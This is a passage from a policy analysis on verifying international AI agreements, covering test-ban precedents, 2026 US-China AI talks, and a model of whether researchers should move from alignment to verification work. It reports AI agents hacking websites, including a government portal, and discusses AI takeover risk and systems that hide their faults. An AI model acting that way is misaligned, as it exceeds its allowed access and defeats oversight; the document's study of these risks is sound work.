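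The Soviet Union couldn't stop seismic waves at its border, so other countries could monitor its tests without its permission. Nobody can detect a computation from abroad that way, even in a data centre that satellites have found. An AI treaty would therefore need the kind of on-site access that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on, and far more of it. They argued about a handful of inspections and black boxes, whereas network taps would have to stay in every monitored data centre.

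Inspectors' access to data centres is more sensitive than access for verifying a test ban because data centres have civilian uses. A country can give up nuclear explosions without much harm to its economy, but businesses depend on data centres, which also store customers' confidential data. MIRI notes that inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately with existing technology. Proving that the chips are doing only permitted work is much harder.

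Seismologists also studied rock, which behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1963, so their surface-wave method kept working. AI chips and training methods change every few years, so monitoring equipment designed today might be useless if governments waited twenty years to adopt it. General methods such as random sampling would last longer.

AI verification researchers have one advantage over seismologists, because they can rent chips, train a small model in secret and check whether their own equipment detects it. Seismologists learned much of what they knew from the underground tests that a full ban would have prevented, and they had to wait for other countries to carry out many of those tests.

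They may have much less time, though. A twenty-year rehearsal starting now would end in 2046, while the median forecast in MIRI's staff poll puts artificial general intelligence in 2032. Vela is a more encouraging precedent because it produced useful results within three years and adequate monitoring within about ten. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says it is possible to verify rules on data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In seismology, that meant increasing the field's funding more than thirtyfold.

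## What governments took up in 2026: the US-China talks

Governments are unlikely to spend that much on verification unless they want an agreement that needs it. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI, and more people called for limits. But by early December neither government had announced a limit on AI development, so verification equipment would have had no limit to check.

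These were the main steps, including one in December that involved only the United States:

| Date | Step | Limit on development | Duty to disclose | Means of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue | None | None | None |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish an open letter | Asks for the ability to slow down | None | Asks for tools |
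| September | The White House announces the dialogue and an incident channel | None | Alerts, with no published rules | None |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the plans | None | Exchange of testing methods | None |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | On military use only | None | None announced |
| 3 December | US companies accept dates for a domestic accord | None | Companies announce a process for internal controls | Auditors the companies hire |

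### An open letter and an incident channel

The two governments had last held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without talks.

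Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Employees of the leading AI companies made the clearest request for verification research in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop better AI systems, which could make progress much faster.

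This open letter is good evidence of demand because the people who signed it would have to work under any limits themselves. But it can't impose limits or force anyone to disclose anything. The signers asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and they did not speak for their employers.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposed verification technology as the answer to the letter, since it would let both countries pace development without trusting each other. Amodo works on this technology, including the memory wipes described earlier, so it stands to gain from demand for it.

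The Center for American Progress, another think tank, tried to get pacing onto the agenda for September. It argued that to keep AI under control, people mainly need time, and it wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on the subject.

The September summit produced a more modest agreement to hold a dialogue and "exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit. The fact sheet also announced a communication channel for AI incidents but didn't define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

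Verification research contributed little to the channel. Lawfare published a proposal for an AI incident hotline soon after the Geneva talks of 2024, and a hotline needs no new technology. Recent incidents probably contributed more. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, in the months before the Shenzhen summit, and other AI companies had reported similar cases.

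An incident channel might later create some demand for verification. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company and Washington called to say it was an accident, Beijing would want evidence. Records from a network tap could help show what the agents had been told to do, if both governments trusted the tap. There is no public sign that either government has asked for this.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

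Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

This exchange of information would not require either country to change what it builds. The researchers best placed to help are those who test models for dangerous capabilities, rather than those who count chips or design taps. Better tests could help both governments decide when to worry.

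The two governments were due to settle the details of the incident channel at Shenzhen on 19 November. The best-known result of the meeting was a reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

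Bessent's wording leaves unclear which military decisions would require human involvement. As quoted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version could apply to a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

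It is also unclear whether China regards this as an agreement. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no specific limits on military systems. The reverse happened in May, when Beijing announced an outcome that Washington left out. Both governments can build on a firmer commitment from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

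According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. No army wants a rival to inspect its drones, and an inspector who did see the software couldn't rule out later changes. Even an honest record that an officer approved each strike might mean little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

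Harack and colleagues were much more hopeful about verifying limits on data centres. So the one restriction the presidents reportedly discussed is among the hardest to verify, and they announced nothing on limiting data centres, where verification researchers have made the most progress.

### December, and what comes next

The only recent step that includes an outside check is American. On 3 December, US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines for the voluntary accord the companies had signed with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

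The accord doesn't limit development, and the companies will hire their own auditors. It could still help verification researchers. If auditors learn to inspect an AI company without leaking its secrets, some of that experience would carry over to verifying a treaty, though it would not help much against a rival state determined to cheat.

Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says he would need both the United States and China to approve it, and that few people know what it would contain. According to the same report, he is likely to avoid any major move in Miami and start with private talks.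 Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What the two governments want

American officials have openly opposed international limits on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead because its AI companies were the best defence against attacks that used Chinese models. A limit that both countries obeyed would also hold back future Chinese models, but it would not affect those already in use.

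However, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" after the Shenzhen summit and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks are consistent with his speech if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, with no international body in charge. Under such a deal, the two countries could still check on each other. But Trump ruled out any regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and a strict halt might well do that.

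Chinese leaders sound more willing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including a summer speech in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. Xi also wanted "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, reported that in Shenzhen he asked for more communication and coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control.

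MIRI is looking for signs that a treaty is possible, so its selection of statements is hopeful. None of them commits China to a cap on training, a pause or foreign inspectors. The monitoring that Xi wants could mean only that Chinese regulators watch Chinese companies. China also has a selfish reason to favour restraint, because it is in second place and gains if the leader slows down. Arms control usually depends on self-interest, so this does not make China's offer worthless, but it does make the speeches weak evidence of what China would accept.

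War on the Rocks sets out conditions under which both countries might want a real agreement. Its example is a treaty that would require each side to declare any training run above a certain size and allow the other to monitor it. The two would probably want this if:

- they both expected AI development to continue,
- neither thought that a small, temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and
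- an emergency effort to catch up with a surprise breakthrough would cost more than secrecy was worth.

Trump seems to reject the second condition. He told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins." If he believes a short lead could be decisive, he has a reason to avoid limits no matter how well inspectors could check them. Xi has not said publicly whether he agrees.

Vice President JD Vance has given a different reason for hesitating. When asked in an earlier interview whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Verification is meant to address that worry.

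The researchers are unsure which reason matters more. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes discussions among people who work on verification. They agreed that the lack of reliable checks is a large part of why people see an AI arms race as inevitable, but disagreed about how much well-tested, ready-to-use equipment would change political decisions.

In 2026, at least, the administration's public objections were mostly about losing control and losing the lead, and better equipment would not address either concern. Vance was talking about a future in which the risks had become intolerable, so his answer supports the argument for preparing tools in advance but doesn't show that his government wants them yet.

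Politicians who want more have little power over the two governments that matter most. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said at the same summit that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But her party does not control the White House, and neither she nor Carney can bring China into an agreement.

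### Researchers from both countries

Unofficial talks have gone on longer than the official ones. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held a dialogue on AI with Brookings since 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

Verification entered the policy debate more directly in the summer of 2025. In June, the UN Scientific Advisory Board described four ways to check what an AI developer does: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to how it was used, and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Harack and colleagues published a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their scheme for data centres resembles the taps and sealed room in Cankaya's later design. They also argued that investing in verification now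 could widen the range of agreements governments consider possible.

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China and Jeffrey Ding from the United States. The researchers start from the lessons of past cooperation, then ask how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that somebody could check.

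That is a sensible place to start, because the Shenzhen understanding failed at this step. "Humans should stay in control" is too vague to verify, unlike a specific claim such as "No training run in these ten buildings used more than 10²⁵ FLOP this year", though even that would be hard to prove.

The paper describes three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They seem to overlap with the UN board's list. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and industry. They present their work as preparation for more capable AI, which may call for more ambitious measures.

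The most useful proposal for the near term may be joint research and development that both the US and China trust. It could ease China's suspicions of American-designed equipment, but each side would also learn where the equipment was weak.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined that trade-off and concluded that verification is one of the more suitable areas for rivals to study together. Two of them, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, later helped write the November paper. The 2025 paper discusses a good precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. In an AI version, engineers from each country could try to hide a small training run from the other's equipment. This would also give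 the data-centre methods their first independent adversarial test.

There is also some interest in China from people who did not write the paper. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic methods that can prove this to outsiders without revealing the model. Dong is writing about checks on AI developers, though, not checks between governments. According to Cankaya, Chinese AI companies have mostly not expressed serious concern about the risks, though it is unclear whether they are unworried or just cautious in public.

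American and European verification researchers have not settled when to involve Chinese colleagues. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* lists this among the open questions for the field, which it describes as tiny and short of talent and money.

### Citing the research, asking for it and using it

Documents written by advisers clearly draw on verification research, though governments often ignore advisers. The UN board's brief reported estimates of how long hardware verification would take. IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and it recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

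There is less evidence that officials have asked for the research. The UN board invited Scher to speak, and a Senate subcommittee heard from Kokotajlo. Congress is interested in the Chip Security Act as a way to keep chips from China, not as a way to verify an agreement with it. In the US-China talks, the two governments have shown interest in methods of testing and in a way to warn each other, but there is no public evidence that either has asked for tools to check the other's data centres.

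No agreement uses the research, because the governments have not made one that could. But if Trump and Xi had agreed on a training limit in Shenzhen, the tools to check it would not have been ready.

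## How the cases compare, and what one more researcher is worth

This is how the cases stood in December 2026, with the two treaty designs on separate rows:

| Case | Delivery stage | Time still needed | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's change of strategy | Paper | Unknown, since others have to build what the team designs | Political |
| Compute thresholds | Law, using figures that developers report themselves | None for reporting; a verified cap would need the data-centre tools | Technical |
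| On-chip mechanisms | Deployment for location checks; paper for off-switches | About 5½ to 8 years before enough chips have meters | Technical |
| Data-centre verification | Paper or prototype | At least 18 months to a pilot that outsiders have attacked | Technical |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Paper | Unknown | Political |
| Plan A | Paper | One to two years for the first equipment, by one author's estimate | Political |
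| Nuclear test ban | Working network and a signed treaty | 38 years from the first expert conference to the treaty, which is still not in force | Political |
| US-China talks | Dialogue and incident channel, with no use of verification | Unknown | Political |

Compute thresholds and location checks have got furthest because one government or company could adopt them alone. The EU didn't need China's consent to write a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold into law, and Nvidia could tell its foreign customers to install the location-check software. As far as anyone has reported, neither measure has faced a state that was determined to cheat.

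No law relies on the data-centre methods, but engineers could make quick progress on them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month plan to install a complete system in a commercial data centre and pay a competent team to try to break it. Some parts are behind schedule, and nobody has started on others. Lucid develops this technology itself, so the timetable is probably optimistic. If the system survived the attack, engineers would still need to turn it into a standard design.

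Progress on chips is slower even where the hardware exists. The Nvidia H100 already has a trusted execution environment, which could in principle let a developer prove facts about its work without revealing the model. But Ansari judges that this needs research and development before a regulator could rely on it.

A government could begin verifying an AI agreement quickly, but it would depend on people disclosing what they know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and concluded that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. They expect that a cheater could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

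### A model of one researcher-year

Suppose a technically trained person could spend next year on either treaty verification or alignment. A simple model multiplies together the things that have to go right:

governance value = chance that political will appears in time × chance that verification is then the obstacle × readiness added × risk removed

alignment value = chance that alignment is solvable in time × progress added × risk removed

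"Readiness added" is the share of the remaining verification work that one researcher-year completes, and "progress added" is the same for alignment. "Risk removed" is how far the chance of catastrophe falls if the agreement or the alignment solution works.

The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In the moderate world, alignment has an even chance of being solvable in time.

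| | Hard world | Moderate world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political will appears in time | 10% | 10% |
| Verification is then the obstacle | 20% | 20% |
| Readiness added | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Risk removed by an agreement | 50 points | 25 points |
| Governance value | 15 in a million | 7.5 in a million |
| Alignment is solvable in time | 1% | 50% |
| Progress added | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Risk removed by a solution | 80 points | 80 points |
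| Alignment value | 0.8 in a million | 40 in a million |

An agreement removes less risk in the moderate world because alignment might succeed there without one.

In the hard world, a year of governance research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.0015 × 0.5 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 in a million. A year of alignment research lowers it by 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 8 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.8 in a million. Governance research is therefore worth about 19 times as much. In the moderate world, alignment research is worth about five times as much as governance research.

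Nobody knows which world this is, so the choice depends on how likely each one seems. If *p* is the probability of the hard world, the two kinds of research are equally valuable when

15*p* + 7.5(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 70 percent. Someone who puts the hard world at 50 percent gets 11 in a million for governance and 20 in a million for alignment, and should stay in alignment research. On these numbers, believing that alignment is probably close to impossible isn't quite enough to justify moving, because alignment research does much more good if that belief is wrong.

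### Which inputs decide the result

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how confident someone would have to be that we are in the hard world for governance research to come out ahead.

| Input (starting value) | Lower value | Confidence needed | Higher value | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political will appears (10%) | 3% | 91% | 20% | 46% |
| Verification is then the obstacle (20%) | 5% | 93% | 50% | 37% |
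| Researcher-years to make verification ready (about 670) | 200 | 23% | 2,000 | 90% |
| Researcher-years to solve alignment (10,000) | 3,000 | 91% | 30,000 | 28% |
| Alignment solvable in the moderate world (50%) | 25% | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment solvable in the hard world (1%) | 0.1% | 69% | 5% | 75% |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that the exact chance of alignment succeeding in the hard world hardly matters. Governance research is the better choice there whether that chance is one in twenty or one in a thousand. People who favour the move to governance often argue about exactly how hopeless alignment is, but how likely the hard world is and how good the prospects for alignment are outside it matter more.

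The range for political will comes from Plan A, where estimates for that plan or something like it run from 3 to 20 percent. No comparable survey covers how often verification would be the obstacle. Governance research needs 99 percent confidence in the hard world if both inputs take their lower values, and 3 percent if both take their higher values. An honest person could end up almost anywhere in between, so the model is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it.

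The amount of work left is just as uncertain. The starting value of 0.15 percent implies that verification would be ready after about 670 researcher-years. At $300,000 per researcher-year, that would cost about $200 million, roughly what the Berkner panel wanted to spend on seismology each year in today's money. American seismologists needed about ten years to reach adequate monitoring. If AI verification needed ten times as much work as the model assumes, governance research would be the better choice only above 98 percent. But much of the seismology money paid for stations and equipment rather than researchers' time.

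The ratio between the two fields is easier to defend. In the model, one researcher-year completes 15 times as large a share of the verification work as of the alignment work. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that dividing a field's chance of success by its number of researchers overstates what one more researcher adds, because 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. If each doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress, one more person matters ten times as much in a field of 100 as in a field of 1,000, and verification is the smaller field. AI companies also have a commercial reason to fund some alignment research, because customers want systems that do what they are told. But hardly anyone profits from helping a rival state inspect a data centre.

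The same reasoning limits how many people should move. If the verification field doubled, the next researcher would add about half as much, and the confidence needed would rise from 70 to 84 percent. So the model can support moving some researchers without supporting moving a whole field.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that good verification could help bring about agreements, since governments would want a treaty partly because they could check it. The formula leaves out this possible benefit. If complete readiness raised the chance of political will from 10 to 15 percent, each researcher-year in the hard world would add another 0.0015 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 38 in a million, which is more than twice the original value. Governance research would then be the better choice if the probability of the hard world were above about 21 percent.

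That makes the catalyst claim more important than anything in the table, and the evidence for it is weak. In the test-ban talks, better seismology narrowed the dispute over inspections but didn't bring about a full ban. A rise of one percentage point seems more plausible than a rise of five, and it would lower the required confidence to 57 percent.

### Greenblatt's plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, who later became one of the authors of *AI 2040*, made a case for working where political will is low. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the future by how much effort governments and companies are willing to make:

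| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its lead over competitors | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little institutional support |
| E | Almost nobody | Close to none, so the priority is to build political will |

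The aim of plans C and D is to hand safety research over to AI systems trustworthy enough to continue it. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, a second-hand source, the risk of an AI takeover is 7 percent in Plan A and 75 percent in Plan E. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal.

A plan's importance depends on how likely it is as well as how dangerous it is. Plan A has a takeover risk of 7 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening and a takeover risk of 40 percent. Research that removes a hundredth of the risk in Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.007 percentage points. The same proportional reduction in Plan D lowers it by 0.16 points, or 23 times as much. Most of the danger is in futures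 where nobody has signed a treaty, and an alignment technique that a small team can apply quickly would help there.

Verification research, by contrast, is mostly meant to make Plan A more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, since the plans' risks differ by 68 points. But it's hard to see how a better network tap would do that. In Plan E hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk, and cheaper inspection wouldn't lead more people to try. Verification is more likely to turn Plan B into Plan A, by letting a government that already wants more time seek it through an agreement. That would lower the risk by less, because Plan B should already be safer than Plan E.

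Greenblatt's preference also depends on alignment being only moderately difficult. Someone who thought alignment was very hard would expect the risk after ten years of work to be higher than 7 percent. If alignment needs fifty years, a company with a nine-month lead will fail even if it uses that time very well, so improving plans C and D would achieve little. A person can therefore agree with Greenblatt about which futures are likely and still reject the conclusion because they think alignment is harder.

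Greenblatt's later work on *AI 2040* is consistent with the 2025 post. *AI 2040* recommends what governments should do, while the post is about where safety researchers should put their effort. The best available outcome can be so unlikely that working on the second or third best does more good.

### A case that doesn't need a hard world

*Building technology to drive AI governance*, by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives nearly the opposite career advice without assuming that alignment is almost impossible. Steinhardt argues that safety work inside a company depends on the company's leaders, who face commercial pressure and a race. He also argues that technical people who go into politics give up their main advantage and compete with experienced professionals. He recommends instead building technology that changes what regulators and companies can do.

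The argument relies on two mechanisms from other industries, the first of which is measurement. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. American regulators could set fuel economy standards because they had a repeatable test of fuel efficiency, using machines that simulate the resistance of a road.

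The other mechanism is lower cost. Solar power spread once it became cheap, and buyers no longer had to care about the climate to choose it. Pasteurisation began with subsidised milk depots that proved there was a market. Commercial investment then brought the price down, and safe milk became normal before governments made it compulsory.

For AI, the essay recommends cheaper tests of how AI agents behave, public measurements of faults such as deception, compute accounting, and ways for auditors to examine a model without being able to copy it. It claims that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but often lack the technical means. This fairly describes some domestic rules. For example, the EU requires developers to test their most advanced models with standard methods, but without reproducible tests, each developer largely decides how to measure its own system.

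The claim is harder to apply to enforcing a treaty. Anybody with a satellite can measure methane in the air, but not a computation inside a building. Installing a network tap will also always cost more than not installing one, so taps can't win on price as solar power did against coal. Falling costs would remove an excuse for refusing inspection without giving anyone a reason to want it. Cheap behaviour tests are different because developers and their customers benefit from knowing whether a product works.

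The same formula applies to this domestic route. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that governments will want stronger oversight of AI companies and a 40 percent chance that a lack of tools will then be the obstacle, but that the oversight would remove only 2 percentage points of risk. If a researcher-year adds the same readiness as before, it is worth 6 in a million, close to the 7.5 for treaty verification in the moderate world. Some tools, such as confidential audits, might serve both purposes and provide most of both benefits. Even the full sum of 13.5 in a million is well below the 40 for alignment, so Steinhardt's ranking would require a larger effect on risk or a less productive alignment field than these numbers assume. Steinhardt also helps to run an organisation that builds such tools, so he has direct experience of the work and a reason to rate it highly.

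The argument also has a legal version. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes a strategy that he and Christoph Winter call "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to act later (Bullock 2026). A government could accept this strategy without deciding how hard alignment is. That is a good argument for funding some verification research, but it doesn't show that the next researcher is worth more there than in alignment, which is also a way of preparing for an uncertain future.

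### If politics is the real obstacle

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations can accommodate, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, no amount of verification research will produce a treaty soon.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* makes the economic version of this objection. It estimates that doubling the time available for alignment might mean delaying AI companies by ten years and costing them $5 trillion in expected value. The companies don't believe in the danger enough to accept that, and they have been winning their fights against regulation. Paying for more alignment research would meet much less resistance.

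The model already accounts for this objection, since political will has only a 10 percent chance in it and verification is the obstacle in only a fifth of those cases. Governance research can still be the better choice in a hard world because alignment research does so badly there. Spending more money on a problem that may be unsolvable is easy to arrange but not necessarily useful. If the chance of political will were 1 percent, though, choosing governance research would require 98 percent confidence in the hard world. Treaty verification is therefore a poor choice for anyone who is certain that governments won't act, however pessimistic they are about alignment.

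People disagree about whether verification is a serious barrier. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, names it as one of three structural features of AI development that limit what any policy can achieve, and argues that it makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with military and civilian uses. This argument supports working on verification only if the problem is solvable. If verification is as hopeless as alignment, the readiness input is close to zero and a researcher gains nothing by moving from alignment.

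The way political will arises also matters. Baker and colleagues note that governments cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an AI disaster had the same effect, verification might well be what is missing. But a frightened government might accept crude measures, such as shutting data centres and posting guards at the doors, and then it wouldn't need recomputation for some time.

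### Difficulty and political will

The model uses the same 10 percent chance of political will in both worlds. Governments respond to danger they can see, and alignment could be nearly impossible while AI systems went on behaving well in public. Politicians would then have no more reason to act than in an easy world, though supporters of the move sometimes write as if a hard world would be more willing to stop because the danger would be greater.

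If the hard world produced more visible accidents, and political will were twice as likely there, governance research would need only 53 percent confidence. If the hard world instead produced systems that hid their faults until it was too late, and political will were half as likely, governance research would need 83 percent.

Some alignment research could change this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it can provide evidence that we are in a hard world and so help motivate a response, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes the same point. The benefit could be large. Suppose a convincing demonstration raised the chance of political will in the hard world from 10 to 11 percent. Verification would not be the obstacle in four-fifths of the added cases, so the risk would fall by at least 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction through verification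 research would take about 270 researcher-years.

It is unclear whether a research team could produce such a demonstration. A clear failure in a current system might only persuade the developer to fix that failure. A proof that no fix exists would be far more persuasive, but theoretical results of that kind have been the hardest to get. Still, someone leaving conventional alignment research out of pessimism should consider work on such demonstrations before learning about network taps, since it uses skills they already have.

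### Delay and alignment need each other

An agreement that gives researchers more time makes alignment research more valuable, which the model leaves out. Suppose that in a hard world of the slow kind, alignment has a 1 percent chance of success without a halt and a 30 percent chance with one. If the chance of a halt is roughly 10 percent, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.9 percent. A year of alignment research is then worth about 3 in a million, which is nearly four times the original figure but still a fifth of the 15 in a million for governance.

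In the moderate world the effect is smaller. If a halt raised the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent, a one-in-ten chance of a halt would raise the average chance of success to 53 percent, and the value of alignment research from 40 to about 42 in a million. Delay and alignment are complements, but this barely changes where the next researcher should work, because a halt is unlikely in either world.

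Complementarity matters much more for the field as a whole than for one researcher. A temporary halt removes 50 points of risk only if somebody uses the time for alignment research, or if governments make the halt permanent. Otherwise the model overstates how much safety governance research provides. The case for moving from alignment to governance therefore gets weaker as more people move, even apart from crowding in the verification field.

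It also changes which alignment research is worth doing. Someone betting on a long halt should favour slow theoretical work, because it would have time to produce results, while someone betting on Greenblatt's plans C and D should favour methods that a company could use within months.

### Whose skills transfer

The model treats the researcher as equally able in both fields, which few people are. Baker and colleagues list 14 open problems, labelled as hardware, computer science and machine learning, or organisational. Roughly four of the eleven technical ones look suited to a former alignment researcher:

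- checking what code a chip has run, even if its owner disguised it;
- working out from the traffic between chips whether a cluster did only the declared work;
- detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun;
- estimating how efficiently a given workload should run, and how much power it should use.

Most of the others need hardware engineers.

The best example of work that needs no hardware laboratory is *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which showed that software can reproduce the rounding of an AI chip exactly. It won a Best Paper award at the technical AI governance workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A person who understands how large models run on chips could do research like this, but not every alignment researcher has that knowledge. A researcher who has spent ten years on the theory of ideal agents would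 have nearly as much to learn as a newcomer.

Retraining reduces a researcher's value less than people might expect, provided the researcher stays in governance. Losing the first of five years lowers the governance value by a fifth and raises the confidence needed from 70 to 75 percent. Being half as productive for all five years raises the confidence needed to 84 percent. A chip security engineer, however, might add almost nothing to alignment and should probably work on verification even in a moderate world.

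*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a verification project inside one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, perhaps in collaboration with similar efforts abroad, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI project. The US project would develop new hardware and adapt older methods such as on-site inspections. A laboratory that already employs nuclear security engineers could make quicker progress than a few retrained alignment researchers, provided that some people there understood AI training well enough to predict how someone would try to cheat. One alignment researcher advising twenty engineers might be worth more than the model's average, but only once a government pays for the engineers.

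### If AI systems do the research

AI systems may soon do much of the research in both fields. If they did nine-tenths of the remaining work in each, one human researcher-year would complete a tenth as much of either task, and the comparison between the fields would not change. It changes only if one field automates faster. If AI does nine-tenths of alignment research but only half of verification research, a human year is worth more in governance to anyone who gives the hard world more than about a 3 percent chance. If the proportions are reversed, that threshold rises to 95 percent.

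Carlsmith explains why AI might automate alignment research quickly. The goal, as in Plan A, is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such a system should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and may be much easier. Carlsmith is most hopeful about experimental work, where researchers can test results as in ordinary science, and about work they can check with formal methods. Conceptual research is harder to automate because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which human work is good.

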